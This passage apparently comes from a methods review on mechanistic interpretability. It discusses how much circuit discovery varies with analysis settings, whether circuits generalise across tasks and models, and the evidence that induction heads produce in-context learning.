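Some of the 7,561 analyses may also be hard to defend. Each option has a precedent, but a careful analyst might reject some combinations after seeing the results. The smallest circuits got only about 51% of prompts right, which would be chance level if the test was whether the correct name outscored the wrong one. Comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits because the threshold rule discarded 0.3% of the analyses that used it, compared with 78% of those that used sufficiency.

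The discovered circuits contain some information. Among circuits of equal size, statements based on the discovered ones differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for those based on randomly chosen edges. The study supports the claim that, for this task and model, a short statement about where a behaviour happens depends heavily on the analyst's settings. Mahale planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared.

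### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different settings can produce different circuits because many circuits may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in networks small enough to test every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

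Starting from an algorithm and searching for where the network might implement it did not yield a unique explanation. A search using two different XOR algorithms found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In further tests, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

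These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four input combinations apart from added noise, so there are few tests that could rule out a wrong explanation. The same algorithm in two places also counts as two explanations. Still, perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They add that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control the model.

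The later variance study found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On a task about choosing a later year, two versions of the same discovery method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three edges.

Measured overlap between circuits can also depend on how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ranked the attention heads in two versions of a transformer trained on short logical proofs, one of them with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Many heads had equal scores. When the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, the top ten in each version had an average overlap of 0.666, which suggests a shared circuit. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

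A high overlap also needs to be compared with a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on the same model, overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 at one sparsity level. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking method and the random baseline. Some coarser findings were stable. For example, two ways of representing attention heads gave the same ranking of training conditions by circuit size, though the ranking changed at the strictest threshold.

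### One mechanism at different grain

Different circuits may still describe the same mechanism. One may list whole heads and another individual edges, or a small circuit may contain the main steps while a larger one adds supporting parts. Circuits can also differ because a discovery program must choose arbitrarily which redundant edges to keep.

Makou and colleagues give the best evidence for this view. They studied how models copy a word from an earlier sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data, added a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Repeating the extraction with new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit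 almost as much as changing the band.

Edges that appeared in the circuits for only one band showed little specialisation. When Makou and colleagues added these edges to the core shared by all bands, performance on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal states between bands also gave no reliable evidence that the bands used different computations.

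A positive control makes the negative result more convincing. It used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the model used different components for each rule, and the same tests that gave the negative result detected this difference.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of more common words right, but circuits found on more common words got only 72% of rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They mainly varied the words, so their result doesn't show whether circuits found with different metrics or ablation methods share a mechanism.

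Mahale argues that the IOI circuits do not survive other defensible settings. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. This is evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts and kappa is 0. Two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could produce that result if they were missing different supporting edges.

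To show that two circuits describe one mechanism, a researcher would need several kinds of evidence:

- The smaller circuit lies inside the larger one more often than a random circuit of its size would.
- Each circuit works on the prompts used to find the other.
- Their logit differences are similar prompt by prompt, and not only on average.
- The same intervention on a shared variable changes both outputs in the same way.
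- The tests detect a difference in a model known to use two mechanisms.

### Wording

| Result | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| An anytime-valid interval for recovery lies above 0.95 | "On prompts from this source, with this corruption and metric, average recovery is above 0.95." | "This circuit is the mechanism." |
| Resampling the prompts gives circuits with an average overlap of 0.56 | "The list of edges is unstable under resampling." | "The model has no stable mechanism." |
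| Statements differ in 73.2% of Mahale's pairs | "For IOI in GPT-2 small, this kind of statement depends heavily on the analyst's settings." | "73% of circuit claims are wrong." |
| 85 circuits reproduce XOR perfectly | "Reproducing the behaviour does not single out one circuit." | "The network runs 85 algorithms." |
| Two circuits share few edges but work on each other's prompts | "These tests found no functional difference between the circuits." | "The circuits are the same mechanism", or "they are different mechanisms." |

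## The result generalises

A result generalises if it holds beyond the conditions in which a researcher found it. A result can hold in one kind of new setting and fail in another, so a claim that it generalises is meaningful only if the researcher specifies what changes from the original setting and what stays the same.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Using a version of distributed alignment search, they found a small set of directions in the residual stream that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" perfectly on held-out items. In Gemma-3-4B, the same directions worked about 98% of the time when the rule was in another language but the answer words stayed in English. They almost never worked with a new pair of answer words. Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude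 that the directions are tied to those words and don't carry a general choice between the rule's two branches.

### What varies and what persists

| What varies | Example for IOI | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within a template | New names, places and objects | Template, task, model |
| Template | "Mary and John had lunch, and then John sent a letter to" | Task, model |
| Task | Naming the colour of an object in a list | Model |
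| Checkpoint | The same model, saved earlier in training | Training run, task |
| Training run | A copy trained from different random starting weights | Architecture, data, task |
| Model size | GPT-2 medium instead of GPT-2 small | Family, task |
| Model family | Pythia instead of GPT-2 | Task |

Researchers who claim that a result generalises also have to specify whether the component, its role or the algorithm persists. If head 9.6 stops copying names and head 10.0 starts, the role has persisted in a different component. The IOI algorithm persists if the model still detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the other one, whichever heads perform these steps. A role can also persist when the algorithm changes, since a different algorithm might use the same copying head.

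The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 9.6 in one training run has no particular relation to head 9.6 in another. Only roles and algorithms can generalise across runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes "axes of correspondence" for comparing models. On this view, one sign of progress would be a typology that predicts which models share a mechanism, and along which axes.

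### Roles that outlast their components

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed IOI and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 5.9 was the main successor head until towards the end of training, when head 11.0 took over. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

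To check whether the IOI algorithm had also changed, they used path patching to measure three of its steps at many checkpoints. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating all the heads that could have influenced the same receiver. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The scores didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. The larger models also had high scores, although the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and the others did.

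This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but with a score of 50%, the models may also use other routes. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for heads that passed tests for the expected roles, so they could have missed a second algorithm running in parallel. All Pythia models also share an architecture and training data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might give different results.

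Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the correct name, but the one active negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends only to the repeated name, so it lowers the wrong answer's logit. It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help in Pythia too, for the same reason. The role "lower the logit of the attended token" carried over to both models, but the mediation claim that this kind of head works against the correct answer did not.

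There is less evidence on whether results hold across training runs, but runs can differ. Only one of three runs of Quirke's small arithmetic transformer developed a strong state for the operation.

### The same heads in a different task

Merullo and colleagues also tested GPT-2 medium on the Colored Objects task. Each prompt contains a worked example, then a list of three things, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and a question about the colour of one of them. The circuits for this task and IOI contained 32 heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%).

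Both circuits detect a repeated word and then copy another word to the output. In IOI, the repetition turns the copying heads away from the wrong name. In Colored Objects, a different group of heads, the content gatherers, directs the copying heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Blocking random heads had no effect.

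The IOI inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed in the ways the IOI circuit predicts. This result is stronger evidence than the overlap, because an account of one task predicted the result of an intervention on another. It shows that the inhibition mechanism can work in Colored Objects, although the unmodified model doesn't use it successfully there.

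### Consistency and specificity

An overlap of 78% could mean that two tasks share an algorithm, or only that many tasks need the same components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried to distinguish these explanations using six tasks and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components by estimated effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

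They measured two properties:

- **Consistency** is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **The specificity gap** is the fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits. If the addition circuit costs addition 60 points and the other five circuits cost it 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

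They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the units. The two figures in each cell come from two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Unit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the circuit for the task being tested. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

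A small gap can also arise if removing either circuit breaks the model so badly that the comparison is uninformative. Li and Subramani partly address this by ablating only the components in one task's circuit but not in another's. Doing this for the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five circuits, it harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the target task, or more.

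The results make raw overlap weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. This is less of a problem for the Colored Objects result, because most of the shared components were MLP layers (14 of 17 in Llama-3.2-3B) and Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads. They also point out that the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Their repair experiment doesn't depend on the overlap figure.

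### Roles that depend on the task

Two tasks can share a head that does something different in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state whether A connects to B, B to C, and A to C. Depending on the instruction, the model must determine either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether A connects directly to C. The facts are the same in both cases, so any change inside the model comes from the instruction.

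They pushed a head's output slightly in both directions and measured how later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing from the path question to the direct one more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The same change reduced its influence on a later site in the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then left the written instruction at "read fact 1" or "read fact 2" and, at an early layer, added a vector that represented the switch to the other fact. Both models changed their answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, and kept it on all 512 where the facts called for the same answer. When the written instruction was "read fact 1", fact 2's share of the response of two later heads rose by 69 to 97 percentage points.

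Knowing the current task also helped predict how a change in one head would affect the other. Compared with averaging over both tasks, it reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. These predictions used measurements from the same prompt, so they don't show that the relationship holds on new prompts. The two heads also contributed little to the switch, since restoring either one to its earlier output reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer's logits.

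The weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so a broader description, such as "responds to the fact that the instruction asks about", might cover both cases. The description "responds to fact 1" stops being accurate when the instruction changes. A role claim should therefore include the conditions under which the component performs the role.

### Causal heads and invariant heads

"This head generalises across formats" can mean that the head affects the answer in every format, or that its output represents the same concept in the same way in every format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that these properties mostly belong to different heads.

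They gave four Llama and Qwen models prompts with worked examples of seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared as open-ended examples in English, as open-ended examples involving French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. They ranked every head in two ways:

- **Causal effect.** They patched the head's average clean activation into a prompt with scrambled examples and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.
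- **Invariance.** They compared the head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs whatever their format.

The two top-ten lists shared one head in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other three models. The top-100 lists for Llama-3.1-8B shared 28 heads, whereas chance would give about 10 in a model with 1,024 heads, so the rankings are related but barely overlap at the top. Patching activations from one format into another identified the same causal heads, so the separation isn't a result of patching within one format.

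Steering shows the practical difference. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top heads on antonym prompts and inserted the resulting vector into a new English prompt ending in "salty", where the target was "sweet". In Llama-3.1-70B, it had these effects:

| Format that supplied the vector | Vector from causal heads | Vector from invariant heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" rises by 56 points | "sweet" rises by 49 points |
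| Open-ended, French | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" rise by 31 and 27 points | "sweet" rises by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket rises by 53 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

The causal heads encode the format as well as the relation. Across the experiments, their vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while the invariant heads' vectors were more stable when the formats differed. The causal ranking patched one head at a time, so it could have missed invariant heads that compensate for each other. Still, a large patching effect is not evidence that a head holds an abstract concept, nor is a stable representation evidence that the model depends on it.

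### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Explanations often replace part of a model with something simpler, such as a few directions or a reduced version of a head. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that a simplified model can give the same answers as the original, and so seem to capture what matters, but give different answers on new kinds of input.

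Researchers trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the strongest directions from a singular value decomposition computed on training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

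A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns and did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate.

Models trained on Java code gave a similar result. Simplifying single heads changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The clearest case was an apparent induction head. Simplifying it left 75% of predictions on repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap.

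One explanation is that a feature can matter a great deal on unusual inputs but account for little of the variation in the training data, so a method that keeps the strongest directions will discard it. Friedman and colleagues tested only small models and simplified one component at a time, but the 76.9% score of the reduced head 10.7 could likewise be much lower on text unlike GPT-2's training data.

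### Transportability

Causality researchers have a formal theory of when a result carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. They diagram the causes and effects and mark each place where the two populations may differ. The effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it by combining the original experiment with observations from the new population.

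*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three examples of differences between populations:

- **The populations have different age distributions.** The researcher can reweight the effects for each age group to match the new population.
- **A measured variable depends on age differently, but the ages are the same.** If the variable is only a sign of age and doesn't influence the outcome, the effect carries over unchanged.
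- **The treatment changes an intermediate variable differently.** The researcher has to measure that relationship in the new population before calculating the effect.

The first case has a simple formula:

effect in the new setting = Σ_z (effect when Z = z) × P*(z)

Here P*(z) is how common z is in the new setting. Suppose a patch has a recovery of 0.9 when the correct name comes first in the sentence and 0.5 when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, average recovery is 0.70. In a new set of prompts where the correct name comes first only 20% of the time, the formula predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The prediction holds only if the sets don't differ in some other way that affects recovery.

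Interpretability researchers can often skip the calculation and repeat the patch in the new setting. The theory is useful when they can't repeat the patch, for example because nobody has written the prompts yet or the model's weights are private. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether the theory could predict which prompts an edit will affect before anyone edits the model.

### Moving head 9.9 to a new template

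On IOI prompts, restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run with three unrelated names raised the logit difference by about 2.6. Suppose a researcher wants to apply this result to the template "Mary lent John a pen. To thank her, he gave a drink to". The head's weights are the same, so it will still copy the names it attends to. Several other differences could change the result:

| Possible difference | Why it matters | Check on the new template |
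|---|---|---|
| "He" replaces the second "John" | The inhibition heads rely on the repeated name | Measure how much attention head 9.9 gives to "Mary" |
| The names appear in different positions | The inhibition signal depends strongly on position | Vary the name order and report each order separately |
| Later heads respond differently | They can add to the head's effect or cancel it | Measure their contributions with and without the patch |
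| The corrupted prompt changes other facts | The patch then measures a different effect | Use three unrelated names again, with matching pronouns |
| The model can't do the task | There is no correct behaviour to restore | Measure accuracy and the clean-to-corrupted gap first |

The published IOI algorithm requires a repeated name, so losing head 9.9's effect in a template without one would not contradict it. If the effect also disappeared in a template that keeps the repetition, that would count against the claim that the head has this effect across IOI templates.

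A circuit's success on new inputs can also be evidence against the explanation of how it works. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the IOI circuit on two variants of the task that the published algorithm should be unable to solve. The circuit still performed well, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as before, so the components generalised but the algorithm failed to predict their behaviour. The full model's performance dropped well below the circuit's, so the circuit was also no longer a faithful account of the model.

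### Designing the test

A test of generalisation across templates should settle the following points before anyone patches the new prompts. The numbers are only examples for head 9.9, for a claim limited to templates that repeat the subject's name:

1. **Held-out templates.** Write 20 templates, use 5 to fix problems in the code, and leave the other 15 untouched. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the patching results writes them.
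2. **Entry rule.** Include a template only if the model prefers the correct name on at least 85% of its prompts, and report how many templates this excludes.
3. **Prediction.** Restoring head 9.9 will raise the logit difference by at least 1.3, half the original effect, and by more than restoring any of 20 random heads, on at least 80% of the included templates.
4. **Failure condition.** If this happens on fewer than half of them, the claim has failed. Anything in between is inconclusive, as is a test with fewer than 10 included templates.

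The analysis settings should stay fixed too. A thousand prompts from one new template test only that template, so the uncertainty estimate should reflect variation between templates.

Thavarasa and Sukumar provide a model for this. They looked for a layer that encodes whether the rule's condition is true, and fixed their thresholds before running the main tests. A patch that changed the truth of the condition, but came from a prompt with the original answer, had to flip the answer at least 60% of the time. A patch that left the condition true, but came from a prompt with the opposite answer, could flip it at most 20% of the time. Across three models and six languages, 17 of 18 combinations passed. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, scored 57% on the first kind of patch. They attribute this to their rule for choosing the layer, since another layer passed. That may well be right, but they still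 report the result as 17 of 18.

Li and colleagues selected heads on prompts made of symbols, then tested them on prompts in ordinary language alongside an equally large set selected for the ordinary-language task. The heads selected on symbols still had positive effects, which suggests that the model reuses part of the mechanism. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might only help to produce that kind of answer. To support a claim about an earlier step of the mechanism, a researcher should also vary the answer format.

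The researcher can start to find out what persisted by testing the component. If head 9.9 fails the test but another head copies the correct name, the role may have moved to that head. If path patching also finds the same sequence of steps, the algorithm may have persisted. These results don't show that a head's state would work if moved between prompts, which is the transfer Quirke tested.

### Wording

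| What varies and what happened | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts: head 9.9's effect holds for new names and objects | "On this template, the effect holds for new names and objects." | "The effect holds for IOI in general." |
| Templates: the effect holds on 13 of 15 held-out templates | "Head 9.9 had the predicted effect on 13 of 15 templates fixed in advance." | "Head 9.9 does this in any sentence with an indirect object." |
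| Tasks: 25 of 32 heads appear in both circuits | "These two tasks use many of the same heads." | "The model solves both tasks with the same algorithm." |
| Checkpoints: one successor head loses its role as another gains it | "The role persisted in a different head." | "Head 5.9 is this model's successor head." |
| Training runs: one of three develops a strong state | "Training can produce this state." | "Networks trained on this task have this state." |
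| Model sizes: the main IOI steps recur in Pythia | "These steps recur in the tested Pythia models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters." | "Large language models solve IOI this way." |
| Model families: copy suppression occurs in GPT-2 and Pythia | "Heads with this role occur in both families." | "These heads affect the task in the same way in both families." |
| Formats: a head has a large effect in all three | "This head affects the answer in all three formats." | "This head represents the concept independently of format." |
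| Inputs: a simplified model matches the original on familiar data | "The simplification preserves the model's predictions on this kind of data." | "The simplification predicts what the model will do on new inputs." |

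## One claim taken through every level: induction heads

"Induction heads produce in-context learning" is among the best-known claims in mechanistic interpretability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a hypothesis about most in-context learning in large models. The claim needs evidence at all five levels because it implies that certain attention heads affect the output, that their weights perform a particular operation, that they depend on a signal from another head, and that the same account holds for language models in general.

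### The two terms

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text: [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the current token A is the second "cat". The head attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and raises its logit. To identify such heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models repeated sequences of random tokens and looked for two properties:

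- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying.** The head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

With random tokens, the model can't rely on knowing which word usually comes next. The definition covers only behaviour, so two heads can meet it and still work differently inside.

In-context learning has two meanings. Most researchers use it for few-shot learning, where the prompt contains worked examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", and the model has to work out the task. Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly, for the fact that models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, their score is

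token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

where loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. Most of their models ended up with a difference of about 0.4, so the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

A difference between two losses can stay the same or even rise when an ablation makes both losses worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, for a score of 0.4. Ablating a head that adds 0.3 to both losses leaves the score at 0.4. If the ablation adds 0.3 at token 50 but only 0.1 at token 500, the score rises to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads raised the score in small attention-only models. They suggest that the context made up for some of the damage.

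### How an induction head finds the right token

To attend to "sat", the head has to know that "cat" came before it. But the vector at "sat" initially holds only "sat" and perhaps its position, so a single ordinary layer can't do this. In two-layer models, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". The induction head in the second layer reads this information into its key at "sat". When one head's output feeds another head's keys, researchers call it key composition, or K-composition. It adds a term to the attention score from position i to position j:

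x_i · W_QK · (x_{j−1} · W_OV)

Here W_OV belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. The term is large when the current token matches the token just before position j. The induction head's own OV matrix then copies the token at j.

Both operations, matching and copying, are visible in the weights. A matrix whose eigenvalues are mostly positive tends to map a token's vector to a similar one. Such a matrix raises the attention score for matching tokens when used to compute attention, and copies tokens when used to compute the output. In the small attention-only models that members of the same group had analysed earlier, every induction head had this structure in both places. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) also found a simple weight structure in a modified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task.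 They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the head's emergence.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of the two heads in a comment published with the 2022 paper. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to performance remained. The previous-token head kept 99% when it attended only to the preceding token. The induction head kept about 65% when it attended only to the first token and to exact matches, and also allowing matches on two consecutive tokens raised this to about 75%. The remaining quarter therefore came from something else, such as looser matches.

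These replacements test where each head attends, but the evidence that a signal travels from one head to the other comes mostly from the weights. The closest intervention is Wang and colleagues' path patching of this connection in IOI. A similar test on ordinary repeated text would run the model on "The dog sat on the mat", take the previous-token head's output at "sat", and feed it only to the induction head's keys. If the account is right, the induction head should then attend less from the second "cat" to "sat".

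Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head, which uses positions instead of key composition. An earlier head attends to the first "cat" and copies its position to the second "cat". The induction head then attends to the position right after the first "cat". A head that passes the behavioural test could therefore be using either mechanism.

### The six arguments

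Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They made six arguments and graded each one separately for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. These are the grades for the stronger claim:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
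| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| 4. The same heads also do more abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism explains why they should help | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| 6. Small and large models look alike on the other measures | None | None | Analogy |
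| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the weaker claim, the overall grade was "strong, causal" for both kinds of small model and "medium, correlational and mechanistic" for large ones.

The first argument rests on a sudden change early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Neither happened in one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues point out that models could also be learning to combine layers in general at this point, which would allow other mechanisms to form at the same time. They had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints for each large model, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

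For the second argument, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix every token's key with the preceding token's key:

new key_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

The model learns the mixing weight s, which lies between 0 and 1. The mixing gives an induction head the information it needs without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token allows the jump, but it doesn't rule out additional mechanisms in large models.

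The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. However, the published comparison kept every head's attention pattern fixed during the ablation, so the induction head still attends to "sat" even when the previous-token head is ablated. The experiment therefore measures the effect of what heads write, but can't test a path that runs through another head's keys. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head may disrupt neurons simply because they are tuned to its usual output. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the large models, partly because of the cost.

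The fourth argument is based on examples of individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head met the definition of an induction head and also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another worked on lists such as "April fish: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category, compared with about 25% if it had attended evenly to earlier labels. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they mostly show where the heads attend. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying on a scale from −1 to 1.

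"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is an early example of researchers matching their claims to their evidence. It grades the evidence that induction heads account for "some" of in-context learning separately from the evidence that they account for "most" of it, and does so for each kind of model. The abstract describes the evidence for the general hypothesis as "preliminary and indirect". The paper also defines what it means by in-context learning. Later researchers often applied its conclusion to few-shot learning, which the ablations hadn't measured.

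### Function-vector heads

Few-shot learning has another candidate mechanism. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a few heads whose outputs represent the task. Adding these outputs together gives a function vector. Nadaf later used a slightly different form of this vector to steer models.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

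- **Induction score:** the share of attention that the head gives to the token an induction head should attend to, on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens.
- **Function-vector score:** how much patching in the head's average clean output helps the model answer a prompt with scrambled examples, the test that Opiełka and colleagues also used to rank causal heads.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore also remove heads that carry the task.

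To separate the two, they mean-ablated 1% to 20% of a model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring. They first ablated heads regardless of overlap, then repeated the test while leaving the other type's top 2% intact. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt, and token-loss difference on 10,000 texts.

| Test | Ablating induction heads | Ablating function-vector heads |
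|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, ignoring the overlap | Worse than ablating random heads | Worse still, especially in larger models |
| Few-shot accuracy, other type's top 2% intact, above 1 billion parameters | About the same as random heads | Large loss |
| Token-loss difference, other type's top 2% intact, above about 345 million parameters | Larger loss | Smaller loss, though the gap narrows with size |

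Which heads matter therefore depends on what the researcher means by in-context learning. An earlier study, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), selected heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching alone. Yin and Steinhardt argue that such studies may have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with both properties.

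Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, but the induction score measures only attention, so some of the selected induction heads may contribute little to the output. Using separate tasks to select and test heads prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this asymmetry. The ablated function-vector heads may also have some induction behaviour, even though the top 2% of induction heads were left intact. Still, in models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance no more than ablating random heads, which is strong evidence against the claim that few-shot learning in these models depends mainly on heads selected by induction score.

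In models below 160 million parameters, neither type of head had a clear effect on token-loss difference. This conflicts with the best-supported part of the original case, the strong causal evidence that Olsson and colleagues reported in small models. The two studies differed in their models, ablation methods and selection of heads, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

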